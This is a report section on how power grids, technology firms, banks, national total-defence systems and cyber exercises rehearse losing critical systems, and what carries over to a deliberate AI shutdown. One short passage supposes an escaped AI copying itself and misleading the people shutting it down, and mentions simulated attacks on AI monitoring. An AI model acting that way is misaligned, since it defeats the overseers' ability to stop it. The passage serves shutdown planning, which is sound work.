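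Backup fuel didn't guarantee that units could restart the grid without gas. Some units could burn oil, but one company reported that its units either had to start on gas before switching or needed outside electricity to start on oil, so they couldn't perform a black start without gas. Several companies said they burned oil faster than trucks could replace it. ERCOT decided to require 72 hours of backup fuel on site from its next round of contracts, starting in 2024, though it could exempt units if it couldn't find enough that complied. FERC's team recommended that units prove they can start entirely on backup fuel, and that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restart plan.

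These recommendations were also voluntary. Stricter testing may leave a regulator with better units but fewer of them. ERCOT reported that fewer stations were applying to provide black-start service, and some companies blamed the added burden of compliance.

### What carries over to an AI halt

The live test of a single unit is the easiest part to copy. It is useful because staff have to start the unit without any help from the grid. A hospital or bank would likewise have to run its fallback with every AI tool off, including any that suppliers have built into other software. Otherwise it could make the same mistake as the Texas company that needed outside electricity to start on its backup fuel. The dispatch centre's fallback had this fault, because the ambulances needed a code from the AI.

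A written sequence and a list of priority users would help too. A halt would usually cause a shortage of trained people rather than megawatts, so a health authority could decide in advance which wards get the extra clerks first. It could also plan to hand work over to the fallback in blocks, because a whole day's work arriving at once can overwhelm a small team. After the halt, the same list would help operators decide which AI systems to turn back on first.

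Unlike grid operators, organisations that use AI can usually stop a drill by switching the AI back on. The argument against a full live shutdown is therefore weaker for an AI system in an office or a single hospital department, as long as patients and customers stay safe during the drill. Live drills also matter more for these organisations, because nobody can model a hospital without AI as reliably as a generator, and a simulation of how its staff would cope would depend heavily on guesses.

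Spain's experience is also a poor guide to a halt that covers many countries. France could send power within eleven minutes because its grid was still working. During a worldwide halt, no neighbours would have AI to lend, but they could still send people and equipment.

Power grids and AI differ most in how well an authority can shut them down. A grid operator knows its own lines and has contracts with its black-start stations, so it can list what it must control. Even so, the Spanish investigators struggled to collect data from the small companies that share connections to the grid, some of which had to hire outsiders to answer questions about their own equipment. A government that ordered an AI halt would know much less. It could ask grid operators to cut the power to large data centres, but it would have no list of the copies of a model on private computers.

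Frost, broken switches and bad settings can defeat a grid restart, but they don't adapt to what the operators do next. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might copy itself elsewhere or mislead the people trying to shut it down. A rehearsal of that shutdown would need a team playing the AI's part, free to try things the planners hadn't thought of. Anthropic's simulated attacks on its own monitoring came closer to this than any black-start test does.

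## How do technology companies and banks rehearse losing their systems?

A large technology company can switch off a real data centre for practice on an ordinary working day, because another is ready to take over its work. Grid operators can't black out a region in the same way. Companies use this spare capacity for two kinds of rehearsal. Disaster-recovery testing checks whether an organisation can restore a lost system. Chaos engineering causes small, controlled failures in a live system to check whether it can withstand them. Banks and stock exchanges rely mainly on disaster-recovery testing, which their regulators often require.

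### Time and data targets

In a disaster-recovery test, engineers act as if the main system were gone. They may restore a database from a backup onto empty machines, or move a whole service to a second site (a failover) and then back.

Companies judge a recovery drill against two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest the service may stay down. The recovery point objective is the most data the organisation is willing to lose, measured in time. Suppose a payroll company copies its database every night at 2 am, and the database fails at 5 pm. The restored copy would be missing 15 hours of entries. If the company had set a recovery point objective of one hour, it would fail the test even if the restoration took only ten minutes.

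Some companies run two sites all the time and split the work between them. Others start the second site only in an emergency, which is cheaper, but its backups may have failed unnoticed. Only 33% of organisations run disaster-recovery simulations, according to Gremlin's *Modernizing Disaster Recovery Testing* (2026), though Gremlin sells testing software and benefits if the figure looks low.

### A chaos experiment, step by step

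Netflix's engineers began shutting down their own servers at random around 2010 and later helped turn the practice into a written method. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, recommends experimenting on real customer traffic, because a test copy of a system may behave differently. It also makes engineers responsible for limiting the harm.

Engineers at a video service with a million viewers online might run an experiment to see what happens if the server that recommends films fails. The app is designed to show a standard list of popular titles instead.

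1. They define normal behaviour by a measurement. On this service, 99.5% of attempts to play a film succeed.
2. They predict that the figure will hold. To check, they pick two random groups of 10,000 viewers and leave one of them alone for comparison.
3. They cause the failure by cutting the other group off from the recommendation server.
4. They limit who can be affected. The failure reaches only 1% of viewers, on a weekday morning when the engineers are at their desks.
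5. They stop if the measurement drops. A program reconnects the server automatically if the success rate falls below 98%.

Suppose the rate falls to 91% within two minutes. The engineers find that the app waits 30 seconds for the missing server before it shows the standard list, and many viewers give up. The experiment affected about 850 people, whereas a real failure would have affected about 85,000. The engineers shorten the wait and run the experiment again.

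Netflix also runs a drill called Chaos Kong, in which it rehearses losing a whole region of Amazon's cloud by moving viewers to other regions. When an Amazon region had serious trouble in September 2015, Netflix avoided significant impact. The online handbook chapter *Chaos Engineering* credits the drills, which had already led engineers to fix how Netflix moved viewers between regions. This is Netflix's own explanation, and nobody can check how it would have fared without the drills.

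### What Google's drills found

Google's engineers started a yearly exercise called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Hundreds of staff spend several days on it. They break live systems on purpose, and the organisers bar key experts and managers from helping, to learn whether everyone else can cope. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes what went wrong.

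One year, Google's drill simulated an earthquake near its Californian headquarters. The organisers took down a real data centre in the area and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their own desktop computers, but those were in the disconnected offices. The outage also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their machines. The engineers gave up and went to dinner at the same time, overwhelming the cafes. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in a real outage in 2021, which also disabled their repair tools.

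Many of the faults had little to do with computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the setting for redirecting them was on a system that the earthquake had knocked out. The system for approving internal requests moved to another site successfully, but everyone who could approve them was at headquarters. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people followed the plan in the next drill, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40.

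During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed diesel for its generators, but nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

A tabletop exercise might have revealed that the approvers all worked in one place, but it would probably have missed the login failure, since nobody knew about that link. Google's tests exposed both problems, though they also caused some accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the damage, a technical team reviews every test in advance, each test has a plan for reversing it, and a command centre can call it off. A team may exempt its service only if it already knows the service would fail the test, and Google then counts the service as having failed.

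The programme still missed some mistaken assumptions. Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in October 2012, "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

### Wall Street's Saturday test

SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, has led a yearly rehearsal since 2003. On a Saturday in October, when the markets are closed, firms connect to exchanges and payment systems from their backup sites and send test orders. According to SIFMA's *2025 Securities Industry Business Continuity Test* (2026), about 100 securities firms and more than 80 market organisations took part on 25 October 2025. They made roughly 1,100 connections, and about 98% of the test transactions succeeded. Markets Media reported that a similar number of participants made about 2,000 connections in another year's test.

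The 98% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. SIFMA counted a connection as successful if the participants fixed its faults during the test. Only one of the two parties had to be on a backup site, and firms that normally run two sites at once didn't have to shut either. Participants also had plenty of warning. For the 2026 test, on 24 October, SIFMA's *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* lists three planning calls, practice sessions and scripts due nearly six weeks ahead.

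So the test gives good evidence that the backup connections exist and that someone has recently used them, but little evidence about how firms would handle a sudden failure on a busy trading day. Participation is voluntary and SIFMA keeps each firm's results secret, so customers can't learn whether their own broker failed it. Exchanges and other central institutions are under a stricter rule, Regulation SCI, and must test their recovery plans every year with members they designate.

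### What supervisors require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for banks, insurers and payment companies since January 2025, goes further. Firms must test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, and larger or more important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. In these tests, specialists study how real attackers operate and then attack the firm's live systems, while only a few people inside the firm know it is a test. The secrecy prevents the weeks of preparation that make the SIFMA test easier.

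DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and assess whether it depends too heavily on a few suppliers. For services that support critical functions, the firm needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own work. In November 2025 European supervisors published a first list of suppliers important enough for direct oversight. *AI Operational Resilience* (2026) reports that the list includes large cloud companies and data-centre operators.

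No supervisor appears to require banks to rehearse losing an AI provider, but general rules still cover that loss. For example, a European bank that used an outside AI model to approve loans would need an exit plan for that model if loan approval counted as a critical function. The American Banker opinion article *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* argues that American guidance on models and outside suppliers is just as relevant.

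American guidance is weaker. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, said banks should have contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable. The 2026 revision, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to IBM. Guidance from 2023 on outside suppliers still applies to these systems, but in more general terms.

Supervisors have paid more attention to other AI risks. In July 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) gave banks until 31 October to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026). In research published that November, the ECB warned that relying on a few AI providers could amplify risks across the financial system, even if firms use the technology for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

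Banks may resist further duties. In response to a June 2026 report on AI by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, the lobby groups BPI and IIB wrote that systemic risks from AI are just as likely to arise outside banking. They want any rules to cover critical infrastructure generally. This position obviously serves the banks' interests, but they have a point about an AI halt, since a well-prepared bank still can't make payments if its telephone company stops working.

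### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million machines crashed, according to Gremlin, and the failure grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some computers kept crashing before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

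This was a common-cause failure, in which a firm with the same security software at both of its sites could lose both at once, however often it had practised moving between them. Recovery was also slow for reasons that a test of the computers alone would have missed. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its software for assigning crews couldn't catch up with all the changes. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages so that a bad one would reach fewer machines, just as chaos engineers limit their experiments to contain any damage.

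### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures between 12 and 17 November 2026 tested many fallbacks without warning. The table shows five of them.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot disrupted for almost 24 hours |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Overloaded network, possibly after the installation of a router | Flights grounded nationwide for over four hours |
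| 13 November | Workday, a payroll and personnel service | Recovery site wrote to live databases | Staff at about 11,500 businesses locked out |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Delayed payments |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Update to fix security flaws | Classified internal network disrupted |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Some officials and bank executives blamed a rush to repair security flaws that AI had found. But Hochstein (2026) points out in *Incidents in the news* that reports explicitly described such a repair only in the National Security Agency's case.

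During the Microsoft outage, traders did business by telephone and WhatsApp, and Japanese firms used fax machines, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft outage sends traders back to phones and fax* (2026). Some banks in Singapore couldn't complete financing deals. One private-wealth manager there said his firm would be "in the red zone" if the outage passed 24 hours. Microsoft's preliminary review found that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

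The old methods postponed some of the work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026) reported that the trade checks firms normally made by email stopped and that settlement teams had to do extra work. When JPMorgan Chase's system failed three days later, payments between its customers and those of other banks had to wait, although the other banks' systems were working. CNA's *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth* (2026) noted that most companies' core systems kept running throughout the Microsoft outage. People therefore had to replace messages with phone calls, but they did not have to process millions of payments by hand.

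A drill can damage the system it is meant to protect. *Workday-Ausfall sperrt Beschäftigte aus ihren HR-Konten* (Seyfferth, 2026) relays a report that a backup test caused Workday's outage when services at the recovery site changed live records. A hospital that practises with its old scheduling software would need to prevent it from overwriting today's appointments.

### Where the method runs out

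These rehearsals move the load to something that is still running. Netflix sends viewers to another region, and traders switch to the telephone. An AI halt would leave no other region or supplier to move to, and it would stop any AI models that banks run on their own machines. An exit plan under DORA would therefore help only if it moved the work to people or older software.

Small experiments can also mislead when people are the fallback. Suppose a bank's AI reviews 20,000 suspicious payments a day, and its 60 human analysts could each review 40. If the bank sends 1% of the payments to the analysts, they can easily clear all 200. In a general halt, all 20,000 would go to the analysts, who could review only 2,400. The bank would need 500 analysts, and it couldn't borrow them from competitors, who would be short of staff too.

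The chaos method can still find that limit if the bank raises the share in steps and watches the backlog. At 12% the analysts are fully occupied. At 15% they receive 3,000 payments a day and fall behind by 600, so the bank stops the experiment. It has now measured its continuity capacity and can decide in advance which payments to review first and which to hold. It would also have to check the analysts' decisions, since tired analysts may keep up by approving everything.

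Companies could also apply Google's rule about excluding experts to the AI tools that engineers increasingly use to diagnose and repair faults. If a company barred those tools from its next disaster-recovery test and its engineers couldn't restore the database within the target time, the company would know that its recovery plan depends on AI, even if the database itself doesn't.

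## How do countries rehearse total defence?

Only a government can rehearse a day when banks, hospitals, telephone companies and town halls all have to change how they work at the same time. The Nordic countries, Switzerland and Singapore come closest to this under a policy called total defence, in which civil authorities, firms and citizens prepare for war or crisis together with the armed forces. The military reason for the policy, according to the Norwegian Armed Forces' *Total defence*, is that soldiers can't do their job unless ports, roads, electricity, water, health care and communications keep working.

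### Who owes what

Total defence relies on duties that the law sets in peacetime. Everyone aged 16 to 70 who lives in Sweden has a duty to serve, which can mean military service, civilian service (in a rescue crew, for example) or general national service, under which the government can order people to stay in their ordinary jobs. General national service applies only when the government declares heightened alert, which it may do only because of war or the danger of war. Employers can register key staff for wartime posts in advance so that the army doesn't call up, for example, an engineer needed to run the waterworks. Swedish municipalities must also analyse their risks, write plans and hold exercises.

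Firms' main duty is to keep stockpiles. Swiss importers of grain, rice, sugar and fuel must keep reserves to cover several months of national demand. Finnish drug companies must store three to ten months' supply of essential medicines, and a state agency holds further reserves, paid for by an energy levy.

Norway's armed forces can take over private property in wartime. Each year they write to about 13,500 people to say that the military may need their house, vehicle, boat or machine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Norway Quietly Activates Wartime Playbook as Security Threats Mount in the North*. Each letter is valid for one year, and about two-thirds of those for 2026 were renewals. The expiry date is useful because it makes the armed forces check every year who still owns the property.

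### How Sweden lost its civil defence

Sweden is the clearest example of a country that lost its capacity for total defence after it stopped using it. During the Cold War it stored food, fuel and medicines, kept field hospitals packed and ready, and had agreements with thousands of firms to keep producing in wartime. *Totalförsvarets ledning under kalla kriget* (2017), a history of the command system in those years, covers the exercises Sweden held for its top leadership and for its war headquarters together with civilian agencies.

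After the Soviet Union collapsed, Swedish governments judged an invasion very unlikely and spent the defence money elsewhere. They sold the stockpiles, gave away or scrapped the field hospitals and, by the early 2000s, had largely stopped planning for war. When parliament ended the state pharmacy monopoly in 2009, it was unclear who was responsible for keeping emergency stocks of medicines. In the spring of 2020, Swedish hospitals ran short of protective equipment.

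| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Sweden cuts its civil defence regions from five to three, and later abolishes them |
| 2002 | The state stops adding public shelters |
| 2010 | The government suspends conscription |
| 2015 | The government orders agencies to resume total-defence planning |
| 2018 | Conscripts return, and every household receives a booklet on crisis and war |
| 2019–2021 | Sweden holds its first national total-defence exercise in over 30 years |
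| 2022 | A new structure brings back civil regions, now six |
| 2024 | Civilian conscription returns for rescue services and electricity supply |
| 2030 | The current spending plan ends |

Sweden began rebuilding its total defence with planning. In May 2017 the government told the armed forces (Försvarsmakten) and the civil contingencies agency (MSB) to develop joint plans for the period up to 2020, according to their *Öppen sammanfattning av Försvarsmaktens och MSB:s redovisning av regeringsbeslut 11 maj 2017* (2019). Later that year a cross-party defence commission proposed that households should be able to manage for a week without help, that the country should be able to withstand a serious crisis for three months, and that civil defence should receive 4.2 billion kronor a year by 2025.

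Spending started well below that. The figures in MSB's *Tusentals övade och utbildade för krisberedskapsmiljarden 2019* add up to about 1.35 billion kronor in preparedness grants for 2019, or roughly 130 kronor (€12) per inhabitant. Municipalities received 472 million kronor of the total. In December 2024 parliament approved a plan that adds more than 35 billion kronor for civil defence between 2025 and 2030, compared with about 170 billion for the armed forces.

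Swedish officials sold the grain and closed the offices on purpose, so decay explains only part of the loss. Regular drills would not have stopped them, but might have shown ministers the effects of the cuts, for instance when hospitals failed an exercise. Some of the loss is also hard to reverse. A government can refill a grain store within a few years, but most of the officials who had practised running a county in wartime had retired by 2015.

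### The Swedish exercise of 2020

Sweden held Total Defence Exercise 2020 to find out what remained of its total defence. The exercise began in November 2019 and involved more than 60 government agencies, along with municipalities, regions and voluntary organisations, according to the Swedish Armed Forces. *Totalförsvarsövning 2020*, a fact sheet from the Armed Forces and the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB), gives a total of just over 400 participating bodies, including private firms. In the scenario, the government had declared heightened alert and mobilised the total defence. Participants had to keep essential services going, protect civilians and help defend the country against armed attack.

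COVID-19 then delayed the main exercise, planned for the spring of 2020, and organisers cancelled some parts or moved them to 2021. By then 98% of municipalities and all the regions had taken part in some way, and nearly 5,000 key people had practised, according to MSB. Sweden has 290 municipalities, so that is fewer than 20 people per municipality on average. The exercise mainly involved the people who would lead the response, and nurses and water engineers had little part in it.

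What the exercise achieved is less clear. In MSB's *Krisberedskapsmiljarden stärkte vårt civila försvar under pandemin*, agencies judged that about 70% of the preparedness projects completed that year had increased capability, down from 80% the year before. These projects covered much more than the exercise, and the agencies were assessing their own work.

MSB, renamed Myndigheten för civilt försvar in January 2026, still reports more on improvements than on setbacks. For its assessment of civil defence capability, *Bedömning av det civila försvarets förmåga*, it mainly gathered information on measures that it thought had a direct positive effect. It didn't systematically collect information about anything that had slowed progress or reduced capability, so the assessment shows what improved during the year but not whether Sweden was better prepared overall.

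A separate agency for total-defence analysis, MTFA, spent three years evaluating the structure that Sweden introduced in October 2022 to make responsibility and command clearer. It found that the structure was established and had several benefits, but called for principles on who is responsible and who leads, so that everyone understands the system in the same way. In 2018, the Swedish National Audit Office had already criticised the state's preparations for supplying food and medicines in a crisis, partly because responsibility was unclear.

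### Finland trains its leaders, Norway its whole country

Finland kept its total defence system when Sweden dismantled its own. Since 1961 it has run national defence courses, in which about 50 invited politicians, executives, officials, journalists and others spend around three and a half weeks learning how the country would function in a crisis. Shorter regional courses do the same for local leaders. Participants get to know the people they would have to call in an emergency, which is harder to do through an exercise held every few years. Ministries rehearse together in a national preparedness exercise called VALHA, and the armed forces hold local defence exercises with the police, rescue services and other authorities.

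The pandemic tested Finland's stockpile, which worked better than the purchases officials improvised. In March 2020 the supply agency opened its stores and sent masks to hospitals, when Sweden had few reserves left. But the agency also hurriedly bought masks from China that turned out to be unfit for hospital use, and its head resigned.

Norway declared 2026 its Total Defence Year. In *Hvorfor skal kommunene øve på krig?*, Aarsæther and Gjerde (2026) told municipalities that the rest of the country should now practise for war, as the armed forces already do. Under the government's plans, described by Moholt (2026) in *Totalforsvarsåret 2026*, civil society should be prepared for crisis and war, able to resist hybrid threats (a mixture of sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation) and able to support the military. The civil protection directorate, DSB, planned exercises and training throughout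 the year, as well as guides on continuity planning and on what municipalities must do in wartime.

Several of the year's exercises involved both civilian and military organisations. During Cold Response, from 9 to 19 March, about 11,800 soldiers trained in Norway and Finland, according to High North News (2026). On 12 March, health services and the military practised wartime medical care in Narvik, Fjelldal and Tromsø, partly through digital simulation. The Norwegian Armed Forces' *Arctic Health preparedness* described the medical exercise as the most complex of its kind in decades. High North News' *The Norwegian Civil Defence to Practice War Scenario in the North* (2026) reported plans for about 400 civil defence staff to practise protecting civilians in May, with the army exercising nearby to make the training more realistic.

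Household readiness is the hardest part to measure. NewsinEnglish.no reported that the share of Norwegians who store water had risen from 41% the year before, an increase DSB's director welcomed. A large part of the population still stored none, although Norway asks people to be able to manage for a week. DSB therefore urges housing co-operatives to stock up together and individuals to find a "preparedness friend". The figure also covers only water, and a household that stores it may have no cash or radio and may not know how to reach a doctor when the app is down.

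### Switzerland: three exercises and one recurring fault

Switzerland has published more of its failures than the others, so it is the best place to see what national exercises find. It held them regularly during the Cold War and then stopped. *Sicherheitsverbundsübung 2019* (2020), a report by the defence department (VBS), puts the gap before the 2014 exercise at 22 years. The organisers of that exercise put it at 17, probably because they counted a 1997 exercise that covered only the federal government.

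Switzerland's 2014 scenario is the closest any of these countries came to rehearsing life without a technology. *Schlussbericht SVU 14* (Projektorganisation SVU 14, 2015) describes a cyberattack that leaves the country with 70% of its normal electricity for months. The grid then fails completely for 48 hours, while an influenza pandemic makes a quarter of the population ill and kills 8,000 people. To save resources, the organisers had participants discuss the scenario in sessions of a day or two instead of simulating it, so nobody had to work without power. Participants could also decide how much effort to put in.

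Even so, participants learned from the discussions that they had at first badly underestimated how one failure would lead to another. They concluded that basic supplies would be severely restricted within days and that most health services could manage only a short power cut. They also came to see the long shortage as far more harmful than either the two-day blackout or the pandemic. The discussions again revealed gaps in continuity planning that a federal exercise had found in 2009.

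Many participants in the Swiss exercise didn't know the crisis structures, legal powers and plans that already existed. Switzerland had not abolished its system, as Sweden had, so readiness decaying through lack of practice is a more likely explanation than it would be in Sweden. The evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody had measured what officials knew in 1992, and Switzerland had also created new structures since then.

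The follow-up was slow but better documented than in most countries. *Umsetzungsbericht III zu den Empfehlungen aus der Sicherheitsverbundübung SVU 14* (2018), by the civil protection office BABS, records that leaders had lacked a communication system that would survive a power cut and a secure way to share information about the situation. By 2019, agencies had completed 21 of the 42 measures that followed the exercise. Some of the rest were permanent tasks. The three that had barely begun concerned those communication and situation systems and needed a decision from parliament. Parliament approved the secure data network that autumn, five years after the exercise, and released 14.7 million of the network's 150 million francs.

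The second exercise was a simulation held from 11 to 13 November 2019. About 2,000 leaders from 70 federal and cantonal staffs took part, according to save.ch's *Switzerland is prepared for a terror threat*. VBS describes an unusually long build-up. From spring 2018, participants received a fictional report every six months on a growing terrorist threat, and had time to adjust their plans after each one. Most police commanders only took note of the first two reports, and began to act when the third described their forces as overwhelmed.

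The exercise ran for 52 hours without a break. It began after an imaginary attack on Zurich's main station had killed 47 people, and the organisers sent the staffs almost 200 messages about cyberattacks, a hijacked aircraft, a nuclear accident and poisoned food. The police worked together well across cantons. But different authorities published different cooking times for the poisoned food and gave conflicting advice on whether to use public transport. Some dismissed awkward events in the script as fake news.

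The federal government's seven ministers decided that neither they nor their closest staff had to take part, because they had practised together two years earlier. The organisers simulated them instead. Cantonal leaders complained that this left them with nobody to talk to at the political level, and the chair of the body that commissioned the exercise wrote that the lessons stay largely operational unless governments take part.

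COVID-19 arrived about three months after the exercise. The army's rehearsed procedures for a partial mobilisation proved valuable. But the staffs, who had managed to produce a single strategic picture during the exercise, went back to separate specialist reports in the pandemic. Practising this once, for two days, was evidently not enough to make it routine.

The third exercise, on 6 and 7 November 2025, also tested a new federal crisis organisation, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Crisis Management*. More than a thousand people dealt with a simulated hybrid attack in which trains stopped, hospitals reported hackers and drones appeared over critical sites. NZZ am Sonntag (2025) reported that the shared situation system broke down soon after the start because it couldn't handle all the cantons logging in at once. Federal networks also had problems. The situation system worked on the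 second day.

VBS concluded that a new version of this system performed very well in 2019. The system then failed in a 2024 exercise. The civil protection office said it had corrected the fault, but the system failed again in 2025 for a different reason. The exercises exposed these faults before a real emergency did. But Swiss officials had known since at least 2014 that they needed a dependable shared picture, and an internal audit in 2025 still found no measurable goals or clear responsibilities for the civil protection office's digital projects. The newspaper also had to use the freedom of information law to see the evaluation of the 2024 exercise, which simulated an accident at a nuclear plant. During that exercise, officials gave the public and the cantons different information and forgot about children and pregnant women.

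### Singapore turns something off

Singapore's exercise involves far more of the public but demands far less of them. More than 1,000 organisations simulated power cuts and lost connections in *Exercise SG Ready* between 1 and 15 February 2026, according to the defence ministry's announcement, *Exercise SG Ready 2026 Kicks Off with Islandwide Simulations* (MINDEF, 2026). In two blocks of flats, volunteers went door to door to pass on information and find residents who needed help. In an earlier year, the consulting firm Bain simulated losing power and water at its office, according to Asia News Network's *Power, water disruptions, drone attacks to be staged across S'pore*.

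Some of the disruption was real. On 1 February several bodies put apps and websites, including a guide to cheap meals and the national service portal, into maintenance mode from 3 pm to 4 pm. Two immigration services went offline for two hours on the evening of 5 February. MINDEF's *Exercise SG Ready* announced the times in advance and limited the shutdown to non-emergency services.

A government that switches off some of its own services every February gives its staff practice at doing so and teaches the public that an unavailable service may be a drill. An hour on a Sunday afternoon reveals little about how much people depend on those services, since almost anyone can look up a cheap meal later. The government could lengthen the interruption each year or move it to a working day.

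### Could an AI halt use the same system?

The legal side would carry over best. A government preparing for an AI halt could require hospitals, banks and utilities to name the people who would run their fallbacks, as Swedish employers name staff for wartime posts. A central register matters because organisations may be counting on the same people. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a tax office in one town each plan to call back the same 40 retired clerks. Their plans would add up to 120 extra workers when only 40 are available. Each organisation's own drill could succeed, so only the register or a joint exercise would reveal the shortage. In a similar routine based on Norway's letters, data-centre operators could confirm every year who can shut the machines down and how to reach them at night.

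But most of these powers depend on war. Sweden's government couldn't order bank clerks to stay at work during an AI halt unless war or the threat of war had also led it to declare heightened alert, so parliament would have to change the law to allow it. Countries without conscription would have more to set up, because they have no register of citizens and aren't used to compulsory service.

Public agreement would be harder to copy. Finns and Norwegians put up with requisition letters and compulsory stocks partly because they share a border with Russia and trust their authorities. An AI halt may have no visible enemy, and the executives who opposed the June order against Anthropic saw no danger that could justify it. A worldwide halt would also need the cooperation of the states that total defence prepares to resist, and armed forces that use AI would probably ask to be exempt.

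These exercises also mainly test whether organisations can coordinate. Sweden's leaders practised making decisions, and Swiss participants discussed an electricity shortage while the power stayed on. Cyber exercises such as Locked Shields do make people deal with failing computers, but the participants are specialists defending a simulated network. An exercise on the Swedish or Swiss model would therefore not show whether hospital staff could do their work during an AI shutdown.

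A country that already holds such exercises could learn more from them, with little extra effort, by banning AI tools in the exercise rooms. In Switzerland's 2019 exercise, staffs had to make sense of almost 200 messages and about 300 press reports in 52 hours. Staffs may come to use AI to summarise such material and translate it between the country's four national languages. If half the teams used their usual tools and half worked without AI, the organisers could compare how many messages each group missed and how long its decisions took. This would show whether the people in charge of an AI shutdown could themselves manage without AI, but not whether hospitals or banks could.

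Swiss lessons about a long shortage also suggest rehearsing a prolonged AI shutdown. A one-day drill would miss most of the damage, as would any exercise that ends before the first staff rota runs out.

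## What do national cyber-crisis exercises test?

Cyber-crisis exercises involve the staff who would first notice and have to report that a system had stopped working, whereas national defence exercises mostly involve leaders. GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields have each run for more than a decade, so their history helps show whether repeating an exercise gets faults fixed.

### Injected messages and live attackers

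In GridEx, North American electricity companies respond to imaginary attacks on the grid. E-ISAC, the centre through which NERC shares threat information with the industry, has held the exercise every two years since 2011. For two days, staff receive injects, which are messages describing the next event in the scenario. For example, if control-room operators read that a guard has seen a drone over a substation, they must decide whether to change how they run the grid, which authorities to call and whether to warn E-ISAC. The real substation keeps working throughout. Executives and senior officials then hold a separate tabletop on the policy problems the exercise raised.

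Cyber Storm, which began in 2006 and is organised by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also uses injects, but it covers many industries and concentrates on how they work with the federal government. It involves no attacks on real systems. CISA (2022) told prospective participants that controllers in the Washington area send the messages and players respond from their normal workplaces, following their own policies.

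In Locked Shields, real attackers target a simulated network. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, has run the exercise every year since 2010. Teams of specialists from one or more countries try to keep the network's services running while a "red team" attacks it. They also answer legal questions, deal with the press and work out what the attackers did, and the organisers score them.

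An exercise with an opponent lets organisers measure whether a defence worked. In Locked Shields, attackers can use a team's delay to spread through its network, and the slow team loses points. GridEx and Cyber Storm mostly follow a script, so a slow company may get the same next message as a quick one, and organisers rely more on observers and on what participants report.

### The latest rounds

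| | GridEx VIII | Cyber Storm IX | Locked Shields 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | April 2024 | April 2026 |
| Participants | More than 370 organisations | More than 2,000 people | More than 4,000 people from 41 nations |
| Scenario | A hostile state attacks the grid | Attackers get at data through the settings of cloud services | Attackers target power, air defence, voting and government systems |
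| Main public result | Recommendations to industry and government | Findings about responding to cyber incidents | A ranking of teams |

GridEx VIII drew 48% more organisations than the 2023 round, according to APPA (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities. This was more of a recovery than a record, since 364 organisations took part in 2015 and 526 in 2019. Graham (2025), the security chief of an electricity cooperative, reports that the organisers had added new options for small utilities.

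The GridEx VIII scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). In one part, several drones attacked the switchyard of a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants said government agencies gave them varying guidance on which laws applied and which detection equipment they could use. Utility Dive reported that utilities are reluctant to stop a drone in flight because US law treats drones like any other aircraft. They usually wait until it has landed, which is often too late.

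NERC published its report on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a country that uses drones heavily. It recommended that the American and Canadian governments identify which counter-drone technology utilities may legally use. According to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, it also recommended that military bases work out with the industry how much they depend on the grid, and that the reliability coordinators who oversee regional grids communicate better with the council of utility executives that deals with the government.

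The simulated attacks in Cyber Storm IX mainly hit food and agriculture. The first finding in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) was that cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security. The provider protects its data centres and basic software, while the customer usually controls who can log in and what they can see, so an attacker may get in through a setting that each side expects the other to check. The previous exercise, described in CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022), focused on ransomware and industrial control systems. Changing the scenario each time exposes new problems but makes it hard to tell whether participants have improved.

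LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO’s Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that a joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first of 16 in the exercise. The organisers had added an election system to the networks teams had to defend, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The ranking compares the teams' performance in the exercise, but it can't show whether Latvia could defend its real power grid, which has different equipment and fewer experts on duty.

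### Which recommendations come back?

Better communication is the most persistent theme in the GridEx reports.

| Exercise | What NERC recommended |
|---|---|
| GridEx III, 2015 | Upgrade E-ISAC's online portal and coordinate better with the police |
| GridEx IV, 2017 | Give E-ISAC its own backup radio system |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | Find ways to keep voice and data links working, and improve coordination with governments |
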